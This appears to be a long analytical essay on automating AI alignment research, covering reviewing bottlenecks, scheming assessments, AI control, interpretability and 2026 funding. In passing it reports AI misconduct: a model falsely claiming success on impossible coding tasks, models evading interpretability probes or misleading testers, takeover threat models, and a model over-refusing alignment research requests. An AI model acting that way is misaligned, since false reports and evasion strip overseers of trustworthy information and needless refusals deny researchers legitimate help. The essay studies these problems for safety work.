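Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of one model share weights and training data, which makes their errors more alike. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to rush, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections. Eventually, a method for aligning very capable systems might depend on arguments that no person can follow.

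These are mostly predictions, and the evidence so far is about mistakes that people caught. When developers gave GPT-5.5 impossible coding tasks, it falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to find. AI research is also easier to review in some ways, because reviewers can read an agent's full log, rerun its study, or have another company's model repeat the work.

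Research can mislead people without containing any mistakes. A few years ago, many new researchers joined interpretability, where it was easy to look productive. A method might explain around half of what a network was doing when it produced some behavior, which was enough to yield fascinating results. But the part that matters for safety could well be in the last 1%. The field changed course partly because other researchers objected. If AI agents had been running the experiments, they would have produced many more fascinating results, perhaps without any increase in objections.

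### The client who wants seven red lines

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that people can't hand over a problem they don't understand. He starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other and some in green ink. The expert explains that this is impossible, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

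Wentworth expects people who ask AI to solve alignment to be in the client's position. They don't know what they need or which requests make sense, and a more capable AI doesn't change that. They also can't reliably train a model to think like an alignment expert, because they can't tell an expert's work from confident nonsense. Worst of all, they may not notice when the work has failed, and then they can't improve the system the way developers usually do, by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

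The theorist who asked for an agent that never disables its off switch was also a client, but understood enough to see that an agent that never does anything is useless. Wentworth thinks a client with partial understanding usually does better than one with none, and he mainly advises anyone who hopes to hand over alignment work to learn more about its hardest parts.

### Is checking easier than inventing?

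A reviewer of Wentworth's post replied that checking an idea is easier than coming up with it. If that were mostly false, someone who solved alignment would be no more likely to convince people than someone with a wrong solution, which the reviewer doubted. The reviewer worried that a reckless company might ask its own AI for a safety plan and follow it too confidently, but thought a cautious company could benefit if it moved one step at a time.

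The reply seems right about most ideas, but checking an idea can be easier than inventing it and still be too hard for the people who have to check it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about checking empirical alignment work because he thinks it is about as hard as checking other empirical science. Companies also need to judge AI's work in fields such as biology and business strategy, so they have strong commercial reasons to get better at it. Automated researchers only have to match top human experts to be extremely useful, so reviewers don't have to judge superhuman work at first.

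Reviewers can also consider where a piece of work came from. People trust a physics textbook partly because of who wrote it. Similarly, developers can train a model on problems they can check, test it on slightly harder ones, and use the results to decide how far to trust it on problems they can't check. This doesn't work if the model is deliberately misleading them.

Carlsmith also sees limits to the comparison with other sciences. If a capabilities team misjudges an idea, a training run fails and the team tries again, but a company that misjudges a safety case may not get another chance. Because he counts safety cases as partly conceptual, his optimism applies mainly to individual studies. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about combining studies, so both views could easily be right.

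AI can also help with reviewing. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas related to their own papers, including ideas from AI, for novelty, feasibility and likely truth. Automated evaluators agreed with them only weakly, but a model trained on human ratings agreed with them about as well as peer reviewers agree with one another. Such a model could save reviewers a lot of time, but it would also learn their systematic errors, so it would be least useful where they make them.

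Scalable oversight is supposed to help in those cases by dividing a hard judgment into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about using it for safety assessments, because some of the smaller judgments will still be hard and current methods don't handle correlated evidence well. Debate, for example, treats a claim as a chain of deductions, which holds if every step holds. A safety assessment combines probabilities, and the total can be badly wrong even when each probability is right, as the ten studies show.

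Debate might do better than this suggests. A debater arguing that the model is unsafe would have an incentive to point out that ten studies share an assumption. But the judge would still have to decide how likely the assumption is to be wrong, and the final chance of scheming depends almost entirely on that number. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the chance of scheming would be 0.25%, and if it were 30%, the chance would be about 7%.

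### What scientists report so far

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up scientific fields at different rates, depending on how well they can remove bottlenecks in checking results. There is now some evidence from a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, *AI in Science*, 2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

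In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that about 44% of the scientists also said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Hall cautions that they came from online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

This supports the idea that the bottleneck moves when thinking takes less effort, but it isn't strong evidence that judgment becomes the limit. Many of the later stages involve physical experiments, while alignment researchers run most of theirs on computers. A hypothesis can stay in the backlog because the lab is busy, even if everyone would know how to interpret the result. The survey also didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses. Codreanu says in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that many seem worth considering, but a backlog could also grow because AI makes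 mediocre ideas easy to produce.

The time scientists spend checking AI's work is more relevant. They save nearly seven hours a week with AI on average, and 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time on checking. A quarter of seven hours is an hour and 45 minutes, so AI is still well worth using. But if agents produced 20 times as much and each result took as long to check as it does now, checking would take 35 hours a week.

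How much checking people do also depends on the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise something after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. This suggests that reviewing could use up expert time first, though scientists may also check a lot of output without telling the chatbot.

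An experiment can sometimes replace expert judgment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two candidates, and the company's Co-Scientist system chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the AI's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are too few to show that AI is better at choosing candidates, but the tests showed which ones worked without relying on anyone's opinion. Researchers have no comparable test for whether a model is scheming.

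### Is judgment a sixth input?

Most shortages of judgment are shortages of labor or insight, though judgment could count as a sixth input alongside labor, insight, compute, human data and model access. It can be scarce when the other five are plentiful, and AI labor can't fully replace it until people have good reason to trust AI's judgment.

Reviewers often know what to do but lack the time. They can read an agent's code, repeat its analysis and check whether test questions leaked into the training data. Twice as many competent reviewers could get through about twice as many studies, and AI can already do some of the work. This kind of reviewing is labor, even if a company still wants people to do part of it.

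Sometimes, though, reviewers don't know what would count as a good result, and judging the work takes insight. More reviewers wouldn't have helped the team whose lie detector may only have learned to spot uncertainty, because nobody knew how to measure what a model believes. The overall safety assessment needs a lot of this insight, because nobody yet has a reliable way to measure whether a capable model is scheming or to combine the indirect evidence.

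Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help show whether judging results is limited by labor or by insight. One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. If reviewers find many more errors when they have twice as long, they were short of time. If they keep missing the same errors however long they look, they probably lack a concept or a method. But the experiment can't include errors that nobody has thought of, and one of those could cause a safety assessment to fail.

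## Why do researchers disagree about what limits the same agenda?

In his notes, Africa attributes two answers to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on AI control. The first is that alignment research is short of people who can carry out difficult projects well, and the second is that the main shortage is research taste. These views are compatible because running a hard project and choosing the right one are different jobs. Many disagreements between researchers have a similar explanation.

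### Safer next models or an aligned superintelligence

In an online exchange about handing work over to AI, Greenblatt guessed that a huge amount of fairly ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The research would focus on the first AI systems to which people hand over most decisions and labor, and it would aim to keep them from deliberately misleading their testers or doing plainly dangerous things. He expected it to take some conceptual work but no deep new understanding.

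A critic replied that ordinary research was nowhere near most of the work on any route to solving alignment that the critic knew of. If Greenblatt knew of a route where it was, the critic said, he should write it up and ask a funder to pay every capable researcher to start now. Greenblatt answered that he doesn't think in terms of the work needed to "solve alignment". He said he has a long list of things that would reduce the risk, and that many of them will be much easier once researchers have powerful AI systems to experiment on.

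Researchers who measure progress by how much the risk falls, as Greenblatt does, will see plenty of work for AI agents, while those who measure it by how far off a full solution is will mostly see missing ideas.

The critic also objected that many of Greenblatt's measures would work or fail together, like studies that share an assumption. This objection applies to either goal. If ten measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk and work independently, a 50% risk falls to about 5%. If there is a 30% chance that all ten fail together, it falls only to about 19%.

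The wider dispute is about "prosaic" alignment, which improves existing machine-learning methods without waiting for a new theory. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, summarizes both sides. Critics think these methods probably won't work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Companies have to align a model before they can release it, so critics think the work mostly helps companies move faster. Defenders think the work teaches researchers a lot about alignment and, at the very least, should let people safely use AI that is a generation or two more advanced, which can then help with the rest. A defender can therefore call safety training labor-limited while a critic calls it insight-limited, even if they agree about the result of every experiment.

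The word "alignment" covers more than these two goals. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe three ideals:

- Task reliability: an AI's measurable behavior matches what its developers intended.
- Social judiciousness: AI systems in realistic use meet some outside standard of good conduct.
- Takeover avoidance: very capable AI systems don't pursue aims that would lead them to take over.

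Jha and colleagues argue that work on one ideal can set back another. The ideals also seem to need different inputs. Agents can already help a lot with task reliability because it has benchmarks. Researchers who study social judiciousness need human participants and some agreement about what counts as judicious, while those who work on takeover avoidance can't safely run the most direct test.

People even disagree about whether today's models are aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he considered most current language models pretty well aligned, though he was very worried about future ones. In 2026 Christiano wrote that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. Hubinger was mostly judging the models' values, and thought Claude 3 Opus might have better values than a typical person. Christiano was thinking of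 models that take unintended actions to succeed at a task, so both descriptions could fit the same model.

Christiano also estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. One reader couldn't see how methods that fail to align current models could have a 70 to 80% chance of lasting that long. Christiano explained that "break down" meant people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. That cleared up most of the reader's confusion, but they still thought the case for current methods scaling was very weak.

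### Compared with capabilities research or with its own needs

Michael Dickens, who advocates slowing down AI development, argued that companies with human-level AI would probably put most of it to work on capabilities, as they do with their human researchers. Greenblatt replied that a constant share for alignment might be enough. If a company devotes 5% of its resources to alignment both now and later, its alignment workforce will grow more capable as the problem gets harder. He added that alignment research might gain more from extra labor than capabilities research would, because labor is scarcer relative to compute in alignment and much of the work could in principle be pure theory.

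Dickens also suspected that theory was underrated, but he pointed out that this contradicts the plans of AI companies, or at least of Anthropic, which has said it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will need more and more compute, and alignment research won't have much of an advantage.

They could both be partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that compute has a weight of 0.3 in alignment research and two thirds in capabilities research, and that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 1 in both. Ten times the labor would then make alignment research about 5 times as productive and capabilities research about 2.2 times as productive. If useful alignment experiments also needed ten times as much compute as before, the gain for alignment would fall from 5 times to 2.5. Alignment would still benefit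 more from labor than capabilities research does, as Greenblatt thinks, but its need for compute would halve the gain.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating much of alignment research because he compares it with other sciences. But AI may automate capabilities research well before it automates science in general, and he worries that the broader automation could come too late. Interpretability could therefore be as easy to automate as biology and still fall behind capabilities research.

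Researchers' answers also depend on which tasks they have in mind. Griffin's point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* about unsafe tests applies to some tasks in both alignment and capabilities research, though perhaps not equally. Someone thinking of coding experiments may see little difference between the two fields, while someone thinking of tests for takeover attempts will see a large one.

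### Where an agenda begins and ends

Owen Cotton-Barratt divides alignment work into three types. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, defines them as follows:

- Empirical alignment research is designing and running experiments, given some notion of what researchers are aiming for.
- Conceptual alignment research improves people's understanding of what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it.
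- Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for example by auditing its training data or supervising it during training.

Cotton-Barratt compares empirical research to science and direct work to engineering. The most consequential choice in this classification is to count the design of benchmarks and other metrics as conceptual work. Designing metrics is usually done as part of empirical research and is often the hardest part, but Cotton-Barratt can easily imagine AI taking over the rest of empirical research without taking over metric design.

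The August 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues include all three types of work. The agents' search for methods that raise benchmark scores was empirical, choosing the benchmarks was conceptual, and training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 came close to direct work. Fixing alignment failures needs mostly labor if researchers take the benchmarks as given, but a fair amount of insight if they count choosing the benchmarks as part of the agenda.

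Africa classifies a new test for sycophancy as open-ended technical work, but says a test for deceptive alignment needs formalization first, because people don't yet know exactly what to test. Wehner models tests for dangerous capabilities as mostly engineering. Africa's distinction seems the most useful for predicting what agents can do, because it depends on what researchers already know about the behavior rather than on whether the product is a benchmark.

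Cotton-Barratt still gives a good reason to keep metrics separate. Developers could be better at building aligned systems than at measuring how aligned they are. If so, agents that optimized for the best available metric might produce a worse system than developers would by following their own best guess.

Researchers also disagree about when the work is finished. Bowkis and colleagues treat an overall safety assessment as the final product, so even an agenda full of routine experiments ends in a hard judgment. *Automation collapse* similarly argues that if people use tests to decide whether an AI-invented method is safe, they still have to do much the same safety work themselves as they would for a human-written method. Someone who leaves out the safety assessment will think that more labor can accomplish more of the agenda.

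### Today's agent or a future expert

"Cheap AI labor" can mean an agent that runs experiments specified for it or an AI as good as the best human researchers. The expert AI could supply missing ideas as well as hours, so if it were cheap, it could enormously speed up an agenda that is limited by insight today. Carlsmith mostly has the expert in mind, while the 2026 experiments tested agents that already exist.

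*Beliefs and disagreements about automating alignment* records that researchers were already divided on this when they were using GPT-3 to brainstorm. Soares argued that an AI able to solve the hard parts of alignment would have to understand how to control minds, which would make it dangerous, just as an AI taught to drive blue cars would also be able to drive red ones. Ethan Perez thought useful alignment work might not require an AI that capable, and wanted people to build tools that could later run on better models. Hubinger hoped a model could do useful research safely by predicting what an alignment researcher would write, provided it was only predicting.

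Wentworth argued that how capable an AI assistant must be depends on how much of the alignment problem is left. He measured the remaining work in bits, each of which doubles the chance of success. Going from a 50% chance of solving alignment in time to near certainty takes one bit. Starting from a one-in-a-million chance takes about 20, and Wentworth expected an AI that had to search that hard to be much more dangerous. He also thought nobody knew how close the field was to a solution, because it was still confused about the problem. Someone who thinks the field is nearly finished can therefore expect a modest assistant to be enough, while a pessimist has to assume the work needs an AI that would itself have to be aligned.

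The August experiments support Perez on safety training, since agents did useful work though they were nowhere near able to solve alignment. The experiments provide little evidence about Soares's claim, which was about the hard parts.

### Inside and outside the companies

People working on the same agenda can also disagree because they report the shortages they see at work. According to Africa, Anthropic decided that a lack of context and tools was the main thing keeping AI from doing more of the company's work. Anthropic can address both with shared documents and better software. Africa also reports that Google DeepMind has had trouble filling theory positions, and that colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute have found that Claude refuses too many requests for help with alignment research. An academic might have good tools and a helpful model but no access to the weights of a frontier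 system.

Halberstadt thinks AI companies have plenty of talented engineers who want to work there, but could lack people who care about existential risk and choose research that might still help with superintelligence. This doesn't conflict with Leike's evidence that skilled hours are scarce at Anthropic, because a company can have many applicants and still have too few staff for all the work it wants done. But Halberstadt's view implies that one more engineer could matter much more to a small outside group than to a company that would otherwise have hired someone just as good.

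Where researchers work also affects which evidence they find convincing. Human ideas didn't help the agents in the August experiments, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. People at frontier labs may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas. Someone who works with them could reasonably doubt that the result applies to their team.

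### Is the list of inputs complete?

Some people think structural barriers matter more than shortages of labor, insight, compute, data or model access. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that such barriers are the main limit on meaningful automated alignment research. It criticizes the assumption that alignment research is limited by AI capabilities, and so will become more productive as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded from that assumption that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that progress depends instead on building institutional capacity.

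Suppose a team wants to test a safeguard on an unreleased model. The agents need two weeks to run the tests. The team needs another ten weeks to get permission to use the model, agree with the security staff on how to contain the agents, and persuade managers to act on the results. With infinitely fast agents, the project would take ten weeks instead of twelve. Either way, the team could finish two such projects in a row in a six-month critical period.

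Dickens originally worried about institutions too, since managers decide how much AI labor goes to alignment. Someone else in that discussion suggested that companies might give alignment research compute only when misalignment visibly interferes with capabilities. Christiano, who runs a theory group, thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI will take over anyway because people implement those methods badly. In that case, more theorists would help less than an organization that applies known methods carefully.

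These are good reasons to add institutional capacity to the list, but probably not to put it first everywhere. Chen and colleagues' agents improved small open models without any new institution. Structural barriers probably matter most for work on frontier models and for decisions about releasing them. The term is so broad that it could cover almost any delay. Agents could also shorten some delays by preparing documents or safety checks for the people who have to approve them.

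### Interpretability under different assumptions

Interpretability includes many kinds of work, so people can call it labor-limited or insight-limited depending on which tasks they have in mind. Africa's examples range from training a sparse autoencoder on a chosen layer, with all settings given, to working out what a feature represents. Agents can already do the first of these. Africa also asks whether researchers should describe a model's "persona" as a stable state that its behavior returns to, a hidden factor, or a cluster in its internal activity, which nobody has settled.

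Some of the field's recent problems call for labor and others for insight. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, lists failings of current methods, including interpretations that assume the wrong structure and probes that models learn to evade. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity. Agents could build and test better probes, but noticing that an assumed structure is wrong takes insight, as the dispute over superposition suggests.

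| Question | One answer, and the scarce input | Another answer, and the scarce input |
|---|---|---|
| What is interpretability for? | Catching known problems in the next model: labor | Understanding a superintelligence well enough to trust it: insight |
| Compared with what? | Capabilities research: labor | The cost of finding every feature with autoencoders: compute |
| Where does it end? | With tested descriptions of neurons: labor | With a judgment that the model is safe: insight |
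| Who does the work? | Today's agents: insight, once the routine work is done | AI as good as the best researchers: compute or model access |
| Who is asking? | A company team: context and tools | An outside researcher: model access |
| What else could be scarce? | Nothing outside the usual list: one of the inputs above | Institutional capacity: permission and willingness to act on results |

These answers could all be correct at once, so someone who says interpretability needs more labor has said very little until they add what the work is for and who would do it.

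### What evidence could settle

Evidence has already changed one of these disputes. In their exchange about ordinary research, Greenblatt and the critic agreed that it was unclear whether AI would help on balance, given how much supervision it would need. The critic called estimates of this shots in the dark. In August, agents improved models on ten measured failures with little human help, so AI now fairly clearly helps on balance with that kind of work.

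Evidence could also settle much of the argument between Greenblatt and Dickens. Safety teams could record whether each project was held up by a lack of staff, chips, model access, permission or a good hypothesis. If most delays came from waiting for permission, the ICML paper's argument would look much stronger. Teams would have to include projects they never started, because an experiment nobody thought of leaves no record of a delay.

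It is harder to test whether people would notice bad research by AI. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* proposed giving safety researchers faulty work without telling them and seeing whether they found the flaws. If they missed simple flaws, nobody should expect them to catch subtle ones. Its writer now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form, though a similar one might.

Whether prosaic methods will work on superintelligence is also a factual question, but researchers can only partly answer it before superintelligence exists. They can test each method on the next generation of models and see how quickly the method gets worse. frmsaul's list of problems that are hard to turn into a score includes whether a technique will keep working on smarter models.

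Some of the disagreement is about definitions, such as whether benchmark design counts as conceptual work or whether interpretability includes the final safety assessment. No experiment can settle these questions, so researchers can only say which definition they are using. They also have to choose how much risk to accept. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* argues that companies have a bad plan, whatever the detailed arguments say, because they intend to solve a problem of unknown difficulty with a method nobody has used before. Greenblatt would count a large reduction in risk as a success even if some risk remained. Better data could bring the two sides' estimates of the danger closer together, but they might still disagree about whether to go ahead.

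## What should human researchers do now if AI labor will soon be cheap?

Suppose a researcher has planned a year-long interpretability project, and nine months from now AI agents will be able to do the work four times as fast. The researcher could write up the plan, work on something else for nine months, then hand the project to the agents and still have it finished on the original date.

In general, a delay of w months costs no time if

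w ≤ T × (1 − 1/s)

where T is the number of months the project would take today and s is the later speed-up. With a speed-up of 4, a one-year project can wait nine months, but a two-month project can wait only six weeks. Long, labor-heavy projects are therefore the best ones to postpone, and small ones are often worth doing now.

### The argument from timing

Erik Jenner, who studied AI safety as a PhD student at UC Berkeley, applied this kind of reasoning to his own work on interpretability and mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks inside a model for signs that it produced an answer in an unusual way. He thought future AI could do a good part of this research, and that people might not need the results to use the first AI systems capable of it safely. If both were true, it made sense to postpone the research until AI could speed it up.

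If researchers need a safeguard before they can trust AI agents, they can't leave those agents to invent it. Jenner therefore wanted people to work now on fairly dependable techniques for safely using early AI agents as researchers. His example was control evaluations, which test whether safeguards still hold when a model tries to get around them.

He also favored work that AI would be slow to take over but that would create a lot of work for AI later. For instance, AI may have trouble deciding what counts as a good explanation of a network, but once people have a definition, agents can search for explanations that meet it. One candidate definition is based on causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by scrambling the internal activity that should not matter if the explanation is right.

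Jenner raised two objections to his own argument. Conceptual work is hard to do without experimental results, so researchers may need to run some experiments now even if AI could run them more cheaply later. Cammarata's case for the direct study of neurons supports this, since it drew on many months of looking at them. Jenner also didn't much trust his forecasts of what AI would take over first. He concluded that researchers should shift their mix of projects somewhat but not drastically.

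Africa's forecasts show why that caution is sensible. In March 2026 he told funders of theoretical computer science that human researchers would probably stay essential in that field for longer than in experimental work. Advances in AI made that forecast outdated within months. Anyone who had specialized in proving precisely stated theorems, expecting AI to be slow to learn it, would have chosen poorly.

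Waiting also wastes time if nobody is ready when the agents arrive. In an optimistic sketch, Greenblatt imagined one year with AI that makes research 3 times faster and another with AI that makes it 10 times faster, which together would add 11 extra years of research. He then halved the gain to about six years to allow for integration delays, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety work. If early preparation cut the loss from a half to a quarter, it would add nearly three years of research at today's pace.

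Postponing large projects also creates a problem for the field as a whole, even though a single researcher can ignore it. If everyone postpones them, the agents will finish them at about the same time, and the same few people will have to judge all the results.

### Three kinds of problem to work on now

In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Gietelink Oldenziel suspects that people who expect most useful safety work to happen later are short of ideas, but admits that their reasoning has some logic. However, if good human direction multiplies what AI produces, the understanding people gain now could be worth ten times as much later.

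In a 2025 reply, a commenter listed three kinds of problem that people should work on before AI does most of the research. The examples are the commenter's, except for agent foundations, which replaces the phrase "very conceptual stuff".

| Kind of problem | Agenda | Useful human work now |
|---|---|---|
| People have to solve it before they can safely use AI for research | Scalable oversight | Finding out which checks work on today's agents |
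| AI will struggle to speed it up | Agent foundations | Looking for better definitions |
| A few years of work could make it easy for AI to speed up | ARC's theory | Turning loose questions into exact ones |

The commenter used "scalable oversight" broadly, to include debate, control protocols, formal verification, and monitoring of a model's reasoning and internal activity. That makes the placement more convincing, because people can already test whether a monitor catches an agent that cheats. Debate still has large theoretical gaps, and it wouldn't be sensible to hold back every research agent until theorists fill them.

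ARC's theory has progressed faster than the commenter expected, since contestants have already used language models on its estimation problem. People who want to help ARC now would probably do more good by working on the parts of the theory that haven't been stated exactly than by tuning another estimator.

Agent foundations could move into the same group as ARC's theory if someone found a good definition of a correctable agent. Nobody knows whether that would take two years or twenty, so sorting agendas this way depends on the kind of forecast that Jenner distrusted. The sorting is still useful because it gives people a reason to work on a hard conceptual problem even if they don't expect to solve it themselves.

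The list does not include the large group of alignment failures that several good benchmarks already measure. A human researcher who spends six months on another fix for sycophancy will probably find little that AI agents couldn't have found.

### What to build and what to fund

Africa advises funders to stop paying for the capacity to run specified experiments and to support open-ended technical work and formalization instead. His own team concentrates on formalization and strategic judgment, and builds tools to hand off the rest. He also thinks, with low confidence, that the field should hire many researchers with good taste.

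Wehner puts more weight on preparing work for agents. He recommends turning more safety problems into measurable ones, for instance by building deliberately misaligned models or simulated contests between attackers and defenders for AI control. He also recommends writing detailed proposals, so that agents need fewer ideas of their own. Finally, he wants researchers to build automated pipelines now and plug in better models later, as Hobbhahn had urged in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*.

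Wehner's own model supports prioritizing measurement. Raising the safety areas' feedback scores to the capabilities average would nearly close the gap between the safety and capabilities totals, while raising their insight scores to the capabilities average would close less than a third of it. But researchers can't use the model to check whether a new measure captures what they care about, and agents will exploit a bad one.

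Cotton-Barratt disagrees with Wehner about empirical research. AI needs many of the same abilities for alignment experiments as for capabilities research, so companies will develop them anyway, and Cotton-Barratt doesn't see speeding this up as a priority. Help with conceptual work would be scarcer. Researchers could curate training data, build software that gets more research progress out of existing models, and design benchmarks for conceptual research. A good idea for such a benchmark would be useful even if nobody had fully built it.

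This is mostly right about general ability, since the agents in the August 2026 experiments ran on an ordinary Claude model. But tools for using that ability matter too. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared their findings on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They ran each setup only once, so the difference could be luck.

A benchmark for conceptual research would be very hard to get right. If it rewarded proposals that experts found convincing, agents could learn to write proposals that were convincing but wrong. It might be safer to start with past questions, such as the one behind the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, though models may have read the answers. Cotton-Barratt thinks speeding up conceptual research by AI is "somewhat fraught", partly because it could contribute to dangerous technologies, but probably good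 overall.

Wehner also proposes that companies spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times as fast, that month would produce as much as ten months at today's pace. It would also delay the company's capabilities work by a month, which may be why Wehner thinks outsiders can make more progress by building tools themselves.

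### Does human direction still help?

Africa expects choosing good research directions to become more valuable as experiments get cheaper to run. The August experiments seem to contradict this, because agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

But a "direction" in that experiment was a training method to try first. People had already chosen the ten failures and decided how to measure them. Before admitting a benchmark, they read roughly 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They excluded benchmarks on which the untrained model scored above 0.9, because it had little room to improve, or below 0.05, because it might lack the necessary ability. The agents then received a list of benchmarks to improve on and a hint about how to do so for each one. Africa is mainly referring to these earlier choices.

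Both groups of agents had also read the survey of published methods. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap, and agents without it closed 20.7%. The test again had only one run of each kind, but it suggests that agents drew on human ideas even when nobody gave them a starting point.

Both findings can therefore be true. One more suggestion for fixing a well-studied failure adds little, but choosing which failure to study and how to recognize success can determine whether the agents' work is useful. Nobody has directly tested whether these choices matter that much. Researchers could have people and agents each propose failures to measure in the next generation of models, then check whose list better predicts the problems that appear.

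### What funders did in 2026

Funders have mostly responded by spending much more. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists estimates that add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, compared with roughly $550 million for 2025. According to the bulletin, many of these figures are best guesses and some money is counted twice. The total includes policy and other safety work as well as alignment research.

More than half of this funding comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and slightly more than that in August 2026 alone. The funder encourages groups to ask for larger compute budgets and higher salaries.

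| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Alignment theory and experiments, with heavy use of AI |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Expanding its research, which has included AI control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress, and work on its economics |
| Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medalist | $10 million to start | An institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety |

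Resolution comes closest to combining these pieces of advice. Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, founded it in June with colleagues from the institute and from Timaeus. Timaeus is a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute Resolution needs. The grant will pay for researchers, AI reasoning and small to medium experiments, but not for large training runs.

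Resolution expects theory to make automation work better because proofs and experiments screen out bad ideas in different ways. That is plausible, but its founders still plan to rely on human research taste and aren't confident that automation will work in time.

The UK institute spread its money more widely. Its Alignment Project chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The £27 million available averages about £450,000 per project. The institute planned to open another round in the summer, but a similar program is now unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

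Funders have been less consistent about paying for tools that improve judgment. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited projects that use AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, but in February 2026 the funder announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer of these projects than planned.

### Careers when money is plentiful

Funders say they are short of people who can decide how to spend their money. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance over the next several years, but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find and vet projects. The post is also a job advertisement, and recruiters have a reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient Giving separately names staff time as the main limit on its impact.

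Experienced founders are also scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites people to start ambitious safety organizations, and the funder thinks many employees of frontier AI companies could do more good this way. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people.

The outlook is worse for people at the start of their careers. Resolution doesn't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentoring, and acknowledges that this could reduce their opportunities. Yet its founders say that people learn through long experience and intensive mentoring which theorems to prove and which experiments to run. If agents take over the routine projects that juniors learn from, the field could run short of the senior researchers Africa wants it to fund.

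The argument for postponing work is weaker when the work trains the researcher. A junior researcher who spends two months training probes and reading transcripts may produce only results that agents could produce more cheaply next year, but may learn to notice when an agent's probe is detecting the wrong thing. Supervisors could choose such projects for what they teach and leave the longer, repetitive ones for agents.
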